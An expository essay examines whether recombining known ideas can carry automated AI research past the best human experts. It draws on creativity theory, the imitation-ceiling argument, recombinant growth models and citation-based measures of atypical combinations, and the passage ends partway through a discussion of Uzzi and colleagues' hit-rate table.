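# Can recombining existing knowledge carry automated AI research to superhuman capability?

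## What recombination, imitation and research automation mean

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI. They choose questions, design and run experiments, and interpret the results. These systems are mostly language models, which learn chiefly from what people have already written, and much of what they discover comes from recombination, which means joining known ideas in new ways. Some researchers think recombination can take automated AI research to superhuman capability, meaning research that is better than the best experts in the field can do, not merely faster or cheaper. Others suspect that a system that learns by imitating people will stop improving somewhere near the human level.

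Forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer because of a feedback loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems producing software improvements, which lead to more capable AI systems, which produce further improvements. Copies of an automated researcher could also work in parallel, day and night, as long as there is computing power to run them. If those copies can do everything the best human researchers can do and more, a company's supply of top researchers depends on how many chips it owns. Otherwise, the copies are a large, cheap staff of assistants, and progress still depends on people for the ideas the assistants lack.

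Some speed-up has already happened. A team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the team's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Even if the central estimate is correct, the doubling fits either view, since good assistants can also double the pace.

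Patel (2026), a podcaster, draws a stronger conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because AI research seems to reward what current models do best, persisting and connecting ideas from adjacent fields. AI companies want recipes that measurably improve training, whether or not a theory explains them. Not everyone is so confident. In a debate that Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a runaway acceleration of AI progress would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

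### How developers make and run a current AI system

Developers build a model in two main stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is imitation training on a huge scale. The model receives a stretch of human-made text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the word the writer used becomes a little more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months of computing and produces a base model. The base model has learned a great deal about chemistry, law and programming, but only because such knowledge helps it predict what people wrote.

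Post-training often begins with more imitation, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries a problem, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks a proposed answer, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. In AI research, the measured training loss, a number for how badly a model predicts its data, can serve as the score. With a verifier, nobody needs to have written the successful answer beforehand, or even to know it. But if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success for training to make more likely.

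Developers use the finished model for research by running it as an agent. Software called scaffolding gives the model tools and a memory and lets it act repeatedly instead of answering once. An agent doing AI research might read papers, edit a training script, launch a run, check the loss and decide what to try next.

How much of research this automates varies a lot. Chan and colleagues split the work into four stages (finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing results) and observe that benchmarks mostly test software engineering, not the choice of ideas. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them based on the results, so a model that writes a research paper does not automatically qualify. Experiments in AI research are computer programs, so an agent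 can complete this cycle without a robot or a laboratory bench. This is one reason to expect automation sooner in AI research than in biology.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Recombination means making a new idea by joining ideas, methods or results that already exist. The usual way of distinguishing it from other ways of having ideas comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity makes "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas", exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities under accepted rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible.

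Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a fair example of combination. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Duede recounts in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* that Wiles proved it indirectly, by proving a special case of the Modularity Theorem, which connects two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms. Other mathematicians had already conjectured this connection, but proving it took much new technique, so "combination" describes the overall plan of the proof better than it describes each step.

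The cap set problem, which Duede also discusses, is an example of exploration. A cap set in eight dimensions is a collection of points, each with eight coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate (counting modulo 3). The problem is to find how large such a set can be. Researchers had a language model write and rewrite a short function that ranks which points to add next, while a fixed program checked and measured the resulting sets. High-scoring functions went back into the model's prompt. After about a million rounds, the system had found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The definition of a cap set stayed the same throughout, so the system was searching a space that already existed.

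Non-Euclidean geometry is the standard example of transformation. Euclid assumed that exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point off it. Replacing that assumption with no parallels, or at least two, produces a different geometry, in which the angles of a triangle no longer have to sum to 180 degrees. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) try to formalize why such a change is so disruptive. They model a field as a graph in which each rule points to the assumptions it rests on, and they measure a statement's transformative potential by the number of other statements that depend on it. They prove that the statement with the most potential is always an axiom. Everything that depends on a derived rule also depends on the axiom beneath it, and so does the rule itself, so the axiom has at least one more dependent than the rule.

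Boden concedes that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change was superficial.

Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI. A computer can produce combinations forever, but Boden writes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a good combination needs an intelligible link between its parts, unlike marbles shaken together in a bag. Finding such links takes a rich store of knowledge and choosing among them takes judgement, and computers had neither in 2009.

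Language models have since acquired the store of knowledge. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to find associations, analogies and blends between unrelated things such as a blue whale and a mattress. In the October 2026 version, which covers 35 models and 75 people, the people scored below nearly every model. These tasks are quite different from research problems, however, and about one in five of the models' invented concepts reused properties that another model had produced for the same item. As for judgement, Boden predicted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* that AI would have more trouble evaluating ideas than generating them. Where a verifier exists, it removes much of the difficulty of evaluation.

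### How large the parts are

The familiar objection that everything is recombination is true, but it is uninformative if the parts are small enough. Every proof in English is an arrangement of letters and symbols, and every program is an arrangement of zeros and ones. With parts that small, every discovery is a recombination, so calling a discovery one tells us nothing about how hard it was or whether a machine could have made it. Requiring very large parts, such as whole theories, makes the definition too strict, because hardly any discovery would then count.

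A meaningful intermediate definition of recombination takes the parts to be ideas, methods and results that specialists would recognise as already known. The economist Martin Weitzman used parts of this kind when he modelled economic growth as the combining of old ideas into new ones.

On this reading, whether something is a recombination depends on when it is made. Wiles could use modular forms as a known part, but Fermat could not have. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues similarly that, in Boden's scheme, one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only after fixing where exploration starts. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and only the latter count as research results. An AI system that reinvents a proof from a forgotten journal may have done something impressive, but it has not added to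 published knowledge.

Some cases are still hard to classify, such as non-Euclidean geometry. Geometers had long tried to prove the parallel postulate by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. The postulate and this method were both already known, so one could call non-Euclidean geometry a recombination. But the willingness to accept the result as a geometry rather than a failed proof was new, and it is not obvious how to count that willingness as a part. Most discoveries are probably a similar mix of known parts and something else. The question for any particular discovery is how much of it a specialist would have recognised the day before, and how much it depended on the rest.

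### Three claims about what recombination can do

People who argue about recombination often slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

The most modest claim is that recombination can yield new results, which has been clear for decades. In 1986 Don Swanson formed a new medical hypothesis by connecting research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome. King concludes more generally that the literature can contain implicit hypotheses that go unnoticed because no human can read and integrate all of it.

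A much bolder claim is that recombination can yield results beyond the best humans. Swanson's hypothesis doesn't support it, since a physician who had read both literatures might have had the same thought. Better evidence would be AI solutions to problems that strong experts had worked on for years without success, which is why AI proofs of famous conjectures matter so much to this debate. Even then, it can be hard to distinguish better from faster. A system that succeeds because it has read everything may have done nothing that an expert with unlimited time could not do, but "merely faster" seems the wrong description if the expert would have needed several lifetimes.

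Another claim is that recombination can sustain research that keeps improving AI. One successful combination won't sustain it if the stock of useful parts then runs low, or if each further gain takes more work than the last. The hope is that advances will compound, each making the next come sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions against reading early signs as compounding, because growing automation may simply be what it takes to hold the current pace. Chan and colleagues add that shortages of computing power could dampen any acceleration.

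Sustained improvement does not strictly require superhuman research either. A very large number of automated researchers, each about as good as a competent human, might keep AI improving for some time. Conversely, AI progress could slow because of a shortage of chips even if a system surpassed the best humans on many problems.

### The imitation ceiling as an argument

The imitation ceiling is the supposed limit that a model trained by imitation cannot do better than the people whose work it learned from. A related limit is familiar from distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". As *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists. Put humanity in the place of the teacher and the worry about research follows naturally. Set out in steps,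 it runs roughly like this:

1. Imitation training rewards a model for matching what people produced, and never for improving on it.
2. A base model is therefore, at any given task, at most as good as the best people in its training data.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the base model's better answers more frequent, but it adds no ability that the base model lacked.
4. Tools, scaffolding and the recombination of known ideas do not lift the system above what those same people could achieve.
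5. So AI systems of this type may equal the best human researchers, and may well be faster and cheaper, but they will not do better research.

Someone who accepts this argument can still accept that recombination yields many new results. The conclusion conflicts only with the claim about going beyond the best humans, and it leaves open how far a large workforce of human-level systems could advance AI. The steps can also be tested separately. If a model outperformed every source it had learned from by imitation, which is known as transcendence, it would be a counterexample to the step from matching people to never exceeding them, but it would not resolve any question about reinforcement learning.

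Very different kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Economists use idea production functions, which relate the rate of new ideas to research effort and the existing stock of ideas, to work out what follows if new ideas are combinations of old ones. Studies of papers and patents measure atypicality, or how unusual a paper's combination of sources is, and the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources. Training experiments bear on the ceiling most directly, because the experimenter can control what a model learned from and can compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers can also break down finished discoveries in algorithms and mathematics, and past advances in AI itself, to look for known pieces. Measurements of AI systems doing research come closest to the question in dispute, but they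 become outdated quickly. Forecasters estimate numerically what the other evidence might imply when combined.

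## Growth models in which new ideas are combinations of old ones

Growth theorists usually treat the stock of knowledge as a single number. The standard idea production function, which goes back to the economists Paul Romer and Charles Jones, doesn't describe how old ideas lead to new ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, fills this gap with a model in which researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones.

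### Weitzman's pairs

Tsur and Zemel (2006) give a compact version of Weitzman's mechanism in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 different pairs. Researchers have already tried last period's pairs, so the number of untried pairs is this period's total minus last period's. Some share of the untried pairs are useful and join the stock as new ideas, which can then be paired with everything already there.

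Suppose a society starts with 10 ideas, tests every untried pair each period, and finds that one in ten succeeds. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, so the first period yields 4.5 new ideas on average and the stock rises to 14.5. Those 14.5 ideas make about 98 pairs. The society has already tried 45 of them, so it tests the other 53, and about 5.3 succeed. This brings the stock to 19.8, and over the next five periods it rises to 28.6, 49.4, about 130, about 845, and more than 35,000.

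For the first few periods this looks much like ordinary exponential growth, with the stock rising by 45%, then 36%, then 44%. After that the growth rate rises sharply, to 73%, 162% and about 550%, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, starts from 100 ideas with a 1% success rate and gets the same long period of slower growth followed by an explosion. Weitzman remarks in passing that the pattern fits the very long history of innovation. But it doesn't fit the last hundred years, during which income per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate.

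The explosion depends on the success rate staying at one in ten. Suppose the rate falls as ideas accumulate, to one in A when the stock is A, perhaps because large assemblies of ideas are harder to join than small ones. The first period is the same as before. After that, even with unlimited testing, the stock goes 14.5, 18.1, 21.3, 24.2. Each period adds less than the one before because, although there are always more pairs to try, a smaller share of them succeed. Weitzman explored several such cases. According to the essay, growth can stop altogether if combining ideas gets steadily harder, and it can become infinite in finite time if combining gets easier.

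### Testing as the bottleneck

Weitzman's own explanation for steady growth is that testing takes resources. If the success rate is again a constant one in ten, but the society can test at most 50 pairs a period, the first period is unaffected because there are only 45 pairs to test. From then on the society gains 5 ideas a period, however many pairs remain untested. After 100 periods it has about 510 ideas, which form roughly 130,000 pairs, and it has tested fewer than 4% of them. Doubling the number of tests per period would double the rate of discovery. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit to growth is less our ability to generate ideas than our ability to process "an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

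The model itself limits total research spending rather than the number of tests. Let H be the number of untried combinations and R the total spending on research. Each combination then gets R/H and succeeds with probability π(R/H), which rises with spending but with diminishing returns. The expected number of new ideas is H·π(R/H). When H becomes enormous, each combination gets almost nothing, and for tiny amounts of spending π is close to a straight line through zero with slope π′(0). The expected number of new ideas therefore approaches π′(0)·R. In the long run, research spending alone determines the number of new ideas, and each one costs about 1/π′(0).

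With a fixed cap, the stock of ideas grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Weitzman's economy avoids this because it spends a constant share of its output on research, and its output grows with its knowledge. If the society in the example could run one test for each idea it has, 10 ideas would allow 10 tests and yield one new idea, 11 ideas would allow 11 tests, and the stock would grow by 10% a period indefinitely. So the model explains steady exponential growth as the result of limited research spending, since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the resources for testing them.

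This limit can arrive abruptly. At $1 million a test, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests a year. In the essay's example, the number of untried pairs grows from 1.6 million in the fifth period, which would be affordable to test, to 153 million in the sixth, which would not.

Tsur and Zemel's model determines how much an economy spends on research instead of fixing the share in advance. They find that growth isn't guaranteed even though combinations never run out. Some economies can't sustain growth because the long-run return on investment is too low to compensate people for postponing consumption. Others could sustain it but start with too little capital for their level of knowledge, so they eventually stop doing research and stagnate.

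The time and computing power needed to test an idea vary widely by field. A proof checker can test a mathematical argument on a computer, while a full-scale test of a new training method for language models can occupy an expensive cluster for weeks. If Weitzman is right about the bottleneck, automated AI research should run short of computing power for experiments long before it runs short of things to combine. Automating the work of proposing combinations would then help less than one might hope, unless it also reduced the computing power needed for testing or improved the choice of tests.

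### The best of many draws

In the modeling so far, an idea is either useful or useless. This leaves out quality, which is most of what matters about a technology. In the essay's example, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was a better source of light than the candle, not because it gave us a second useful source.

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tries to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, each attempt at a new technique is a random draw from a distribution of possible efficiencies. Society uses only the best draw so far, and a breakthrough is a draw that beats it. As technology improves, each attempt is therefore less likely to produce a breakthrough.

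How much rarer new records become does not depend on the distribution. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, just as the chance that today is the hottest of K comparable days is 1/K. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a more precise version. If F̄(x) is the probability that a single draw exceeds x, and Z is the best of K draws, then the distribution of K·F̄(Z) approaches a fixed distribution with mean 1 as K grows. The best of K draws is therefore roughly the level that only one draw in K would exceed, and one can estimate it by solving F̄(Z) = 1/K.

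The solution depends heavily on the upper tail of the distribution, which determines how quickly very good draws become rare. A Pareto distribution has a thick tail, F̄(x) = x^(−β), so the best of K draws grows like K^(1/β). If β is 3, a thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best draw by 10. An exponential distribution has a thin tail, F̄(x) = e^(−θx), so the best draw is about ln(K)/θ, and the same increase adds only ln(1000)/θ, or about 6.9/θ. With θ = 1, the best draw is about 6.9 after a thousand draws, 13.8 after a million, and 20.7 after a billion, so the first thousandfold increase doubles it and the second raises it by half.

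This is why Kortum needed a Pareto tail. The number of draws would grow exponentially if, for example, each researcher made one draw a year and the number of researchers grew exponentially. With a Pareto tail, productivity would then grow exponentially too. With an exponential tail, it would grow only linearly, so its growth rate would fall toward zero. Jones was uncomfortable with economic growth depending on such a specific assumption about the distribution of ideas, and he noticed that Kortum's model didn't include combinations.

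Jones therefore replaces the draws with recipes. If each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or out of it, there are 2^N possible recipes, and every additional ingredient doubles the number. If each recipe's productivity is drawn from the thin-tailed exponential distribution, the best recipe's productivity is about ln(2^N)/θ, which equals N·ln(2)/θ. The logarithm that made progress slow now cancels the exponent, so the best recipe's productivity rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Ten more ingredients multiply the number of recipes by about a thousand, which again adds about 6.9/θ. If N grows exponentially, the best recipe's productivity grows at the same rate.

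The results differ for distributions with other tails, which the table lists from thick to thin. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has an extremely thin tail.

| Tail | Best of K draws grows like | If K grows exponentially | If K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Steady exponential growth | Explosive growth |
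| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | ln K | Straight-line improvement | Steady exponential growth |
| Normal | √(ln K) | Slower than a straight line | Steady exponential growth, at half the rate of N |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | Very slow improvement | Straight-line improvement |

Combination alone does not drive growth in this model either. The number of ingredients grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does, and Jones ties that number to population. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in the best recipe would slow. Whether a rapidly growing population of AI researchers could take the place of human population growth is part of the later question of compounding.

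Jones tests the recipes model against Kortum's by counting patents. With a Pareto tail, each record beats the previous one by a constant percentage on average, so a constant flow of new patents is enough for steady growth. That seemed to fit the data Kortum had, since US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. With a thin tail, each record is only slightly better than the last, so the flow of new patents must increase exponentially to keep growth steady. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 patents a year, about half of them to foreign inventors. According to Jones, Kortum's model implies that this increase would have raised the economic growth rate eightfold, but growth has not risen by anything close to that.

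Patent counts may not be comparable over time, because legal reforms since 1980 have changed what people patent. Jones offers three checks. Between 1950 and 1990, mostly before the surge in patenting that accompanied the reforms, patents increased in 121 of 129 technology classes. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents, which counts patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

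These figures favour Jones over Kortum, but by less than the totals suggest. The breakthrough series was roughly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, which is hard to explain by steady growth in anything. Publication counts can rise because universities reward publishing. The test is also indirect, since a rising flow of small improvements is evidence about the size of improvements, not about whether people made them by combining existing ideas. Studies that search papers and patents for combinations address that question more directly.

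Jones's model also requires researchers to evaluate a huge number of recipes. Just 266 ingredients can be combined in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Jones answers that most combinations, like chicken ice cream, can be rejected immediately. The example is attributed to the economist George Akerlof. Chess grandmasters likewise find strong moves without examining every line of play. In a simple version of the model, the number of recipes that beat the current best grows in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher needs to study only a constant number of serious candidates.

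This is the real disagreement between Jones and Weitzman. In Weitzman's model, each test uses resources, while Jones's researchers sort all the recipes without using any and spend their effort on the few good ones. According to the essay, progress slows if sorting also uses resources, because research budgets can grow exponentially at best, while the number of recipes researchers must examine to keep improving at a steady rate grows faster than that. Jones makes a second important simplification by drawing each recipe's productivity independently, although two recipes that share 99 of their 100 ingredients presumably perform alike. He expects his results to hold if the similarity fades quickly as recipes diverge, but leaves the extension to others. Similarity would make sorting easier, since researchers could learn about untried recipes from tried ones, which is more or less what machine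 learning does.

### AI that predicts which combinations are worth testing

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) treats AI as a tool for this kind of sorting. One of its examples is Atomwise, whose software predicts which of an enormous number of molecules might make safe and effective drugs, so that chemists can test the promising ones. The paper distinguishes such prediction from better access to existing research, such as when a search engine helps a researcher find relevant papers that would otherwise have gone unread.

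The toy society, with its 50 tests a period, finds 5 good ideas a period when it tests pairs at random. Once a backlog has built up, a perfect predictor would let it spend all 50 tests on good pairs and find 50 good ideas. This tenfold gain happens only once. Growth then returns to a straight line, because the number of tests limits it again. Prediction can help more where good combinations are rarer. If one pair in a million were good, perfect prediction could multiply discoveries by up to a million, which is why drug discovery seems a natural place to try it.

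Agrawal and colleagues don't model tests one by one. They write an idea production function that depends on how well researchers can search. In slightly simplified notation, each researcher has access to A^q ideas out of the world's stock of A, where q is between 0 and 1, so that an individual knows a shrinking share of a growing total. Those ideas can form Z = 2^(A^q) combinations. With L researchers, the number of new ideas per period is

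c · L^λ · (Z^s − 1)/s.

Here c is a constant, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The important parameter is s, which measures how well discovery keeps up with the rapidly growing number of possible combinations. When s is higher, researchers turn a larger share of the available combinations into useful ideas. AI enters the model mainly by raising s, or by raising q through better access.

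As s approaches zero, (Z^s − 1)/s approaches the logarithm of Z, which is A^q·ln(2). The whole expression becomes the standard Romer/Jones function, c·ln(2)·L^λ·A^q. The Romer/Jones function is therefore the special case in which search is as ineffective as the model allows. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this case as local search, in which a researcher starts from a combination that works and changes one component at a time, so the number of options examined grows only in proportion to what the researcher knows.

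Small changes in s have a large effect. For a researcher with access to 20 ideas, which form about a million combinations, the last factor in the formula is about 14 when s is zero, 30 when s is 0.1, and roughly 2,000 when s is 0.5. If the researcher has access to 40 ideas instead, output doubles when s is zero, rises fivefold when s is 0.1, and rises about a thousandfold when s is 0.5. Access and search ability reinforce each other, so a system that had read everything but could only search locally would make little use of most of what it had read.

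Agrawal and colleagues find the same result when they extend the model to teams of researchers who pool what they know. Merging two equal teams leaves their joint output unchanged when s is zero but raises it when s is positive. An AI system that has absorbed what thousands of specialists have written might count as an extreme case of pooling, though Agrawal and colleagues do not model one.

The model doesn't predict an AI-driven explosion, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that s falls towards zero as the stock of ideas grows. They reason that the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any AI system, however good it is at searching. A new AI technology therefore raises s and speeds up discovery for a while, but long-run growth returns to its old rate. Better access does have a permanent effect, because q stays in the equation after s has vanished.

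If s instead stays above zero, even by a tiny amount, the growth rate of knowledge eventually rises without bound. Agrawal and colleagues derive this result and acknowledge that avoiding it is one of the attractions of their assumption, because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. The assumption is plausible because no computer could exhaustively search 2^1000 combinations. But Jones's chess players don't search exhaustively, and nobody knows how far good judgement about combinations can extend as their number grows. The long-run effect of AI in this model therefore depends on what one assumes about s.

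### How AI might change which ideas people pursue

AI can also affect growth by changing which research people find worthwhile. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models AI that interpolates, filling gaps between things people already know, which is close to what critics mean when they call AI systems sophisticated imitators. If the AI can bridge only narrow gaps, researchers do better by staying near existing knowledge, and research becomes more incremental. If it can bridge wide gaps, researchers have more reason to explore distant territory, and long-run growth speeds up. Presumably a remote discovery is worth more when AI can fill in the gap between it and existing knowledge. Only people explore in this model, so it doesn't show whether an AI system could make remote discoveries itself.

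In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) give AI a different role. It condenses the stock of knowledge into an amount that a human brain can use, and people then recombine the condensed knowledge into new technologies. A researcher's productivity rises and then falls with the amount of knowledge supplied, because researchers need enough material to combine but can be overwhelmed by too much. Better AI condenses more aggressively, which relieves overloaded researchers but can also discard knowledge that would have been useful later. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves that engineers designed for space-shuttle runways and others later cut into highways to reduce skidding. A filter built for highway engineers might well have discarded the runway research.

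They call the result an AI trap. When condensed knowledge is scarce or overabundant, faster AI progress makes each researcher more productive. In an intermediate range, somewhat below the ideal amount, it makes each researcher less productive, because the loss of useful material outweighs the relief. Faster AI progress still always raises economic growth in the long run of the model, where the growth rate equals the rate of AI progress divided by a constant. Inside the trap, however, the economy has to put a larger share of its workforce into research to reach that higher growth rate.

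Mi and colleagues assume in this model that human researchers perform the creative step. They cite philosophers and management scholars who doubt that programs can produce real novelty, but allow in their conclusion that AI may come to help with the creative step too. If it did, the human brain's capacity would no longer set the ideal amount of knowledge, and the trap might disappear or move elsewhere. The trap is therefore a reasonable worry about tools that summarise literature for people, but we can infer little from it about AI systems that read the literature and run the experiments themselves.

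### A model in which full automation ends discovery

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reaches the most pessimistic conclusion of these papers. It models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but bring larger gains when they succeed. As firms hand more research tasks to AI, they first combine more distant ideas, then closer ones. With full automation, the chosen distance falls to zero and knowledge stops growing.

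The derivation is short enough to follow in full. Let d be the distance between two ideas. The chance that combining them works is e^(−βd/λ), where β sets how quickly the odds fall with distance and λ is the "power" of AI in research. (Both letters mean something different here from what they meant above.) The payoff from success is d^η, with η between 0 and 1. The cost of an attempt does not depend on distance, so a firm simply chooses the d that makes the chance times the payoff as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

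d* = ηλ/β.

The best distance is proportional to AI power, and everything now depends on what determines AI power. Bazzichi and colleagues define it as

λ = m^φ · α^κ · (1−α)^(1−κ),

where m is the productivity of AI, α is the share of research tasks that AI performs, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. This expression rises until α reaches κ and falls after that. At full automation α equals 1, so the last factor is zero raised to a positive power, which is zero. AI power is therefore zero and the chosen distance is zero, however productive the AI is. An AI system a billion times as productive as a human researcher would still combine nothing with anything.

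So the collapse comes from the assumed formula, not from the rest of the model. The formula also gives zero AI power when α is zero. The chosen distance is then zero too, which means that researchers without AI would never combine distant ideas either. Yet Bazzichi and colleagues open with Thomas Edison, who had no AI when he thought of a domestic electric lighting network by combining his electric light with the distribution system for gas.

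A small change to the formula reverses the conclusion. Suppose AI power were (1−α) + α·m^φ, a weighted average of human and AI contributions. Since m is greater than 1 in the model, this expression rises until α reaches 1, so full automation produces the most distant combinations. The weighted average is no better supported than the original formula. It assumes that people and AI are substitutes, while the original assumes that each is useless without the other, and anyone arguing about automated research would want to decide between these assumptions.

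Even under the original formula, the catastrophe occurs only at exactly 100% automation. With κ = 0.6 and m^φ set to 1 for convenience, AI power peaks at about 0.51, when AI does 60% of the tasks, and falls to about 0.16 when it does 99%. A tenfold increase in m^φ would raise the second figure to about 1.6, three times the original peak. Sufficiently productive AI can therefore offset the loss in AI power at almost any level of automation short of 100%, and such a discontinuity seems unlikely to describe anything in a real laboratory.

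Bazzichi and colleagues have serious reasons for making AI power fall eventually. AI systems may concentrate on fields with plenty of data, which is known as the streetlight effect, and firms that use similar AI tools may all end up with the same ideas. However, one of the papers they cite for the streetlight effect is a 2024 study of AI in materials science by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which MIT disowned in 2025, so it should not count as evidence. Duplication is a reason to expect diminishing returns from many copies of one system, but not to expect that the copies would find nothing at all.

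The paper's argument about competition is more robust. More productive AI makes distant combinations easier for a firm, but also for its rivals. A successful innovator then enjoys a monopoly for a shorter time before a rival overtakes it, so risky, ambitious research pays less. Whether firms do more or less of this research depends on which effect is larger. This mechanism does not require AI to be uncreative, and it could push a fully automated research industry towards small, safe improvements even if its systems were capable of much more.

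### The quantities that decide the matter

In these models, the number of possible combinations is practically never the constraint, so it is hard to argue that recombination must run out because there are only so many old ideas to combine. The constraint can instead be the capacity to test combinations, the ability to tell which ones deserve a test, or the supply of combinations that are much better than the current best. For automated AI research, these correspond to fairly concrete quantities: the cost of an informative experiment, how often an AI system's proposals succeed compared with a good researcher's, and how much each further success improves the resulting AI model.

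We can measure some of these, such as the computing power an experiment uses and the success rates of proposals from people and from machines. But the long-run predictions depend on how the quantities behave far outside the observed range. The shape of the tail matters most beyond the best idea found so far, where there are no data, and over a limited range a lognormal tail can look much like a Pareto one. Likewise, if we found that AI systems search well among today's ideas, we still wouldn't know whether Agrawal and colleagues are right that search ability eventually fades.

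The imitation ceiling is even harder to address with these models. Economists cannot derive from growth theory whether a system trained on human work can choose combinations better than the people who produced that work. A growth model can represent AI as a cheaper way to test combinations or a better way to filter them, or it can reserve the creative step for people, and its conclusions about automation follow from that assumption.

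## What papers and patents show about combination and breakthroughs

Growth models assume that new ideas combine old ones. The largest records for checking what went into particular ideas are the reference lists of scientific papers and the technology codes on patents. Researchers have used both to test whether important work combines its sources in unusual ways. Their findings conflict, partly because "important" can mean that a paper is widely cited or that it replaced an older one, and partly because a small change in a measure can reverse the result.

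### Ways of scoring a combination

The usual measure of atypicality treats every pair of journals that a paper cites as a combination. Suppose 160 papers in some year cite both journal X and journal Y. To see whether 160 is a lot, researchers randomly shuffle the citations many times without changing how many each paper gives or receives. If 100 papers cite both journals in the average shuffle, with a standard deviation of 10, the pair has a z-score of (160 − 100)/10, or 6, and counts as conventional. If only 60 papers had cited both, the z-score would be −4 and the pair would count as atypical.

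A paper that cites five journals has ten journal pairs and so ten z-scores. The median z-score measures how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th percentile, near the low end, is negative if the paper has at least a few unusual pairs.

Another measure, knowledge span, uses fields instead of journals. A language model turns the name of each field into a list of numbers, so that related fields are close together. A paper's span is the largest distance between any two fields in its reference list. If a paper cites work in statistics, probability and marine biology, its span is the distance from marine biology to the farther of the other two.

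Patents carry codes for the technologies they use. Kim (2016) describes how these codes separate inventions into new technologies, new combinations and refinements. The first patent with a code for lasers introduces a new technology. The first patent to carry two existing codes together, such as those for pumps and batteries, is a new combination. The next patent with the same two codes is a refinement.

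A paper's disruption index depends on how later papers cite it and its references. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper P, its references, or both. Six cite P and none of its references, two cite P and at least one of its references, and two cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. It ranges from −1, when all the later papers cite both P and its references, to 1, when they all cite P and none of its references.

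### Conventional papers with a few odd pairings

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) analyzed 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. Most of the papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median z-score above 99.5, and fewer than 3% had a median below zero. About 41% had a 10th percentile below zero, which means they included some unusual pairings.

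The team then calculated how many papers became hits, meaning they were in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The table gives the hit rates for papers from 1990 to 2000.

| | Some unusual pairings | No unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the upper half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median in the lower half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

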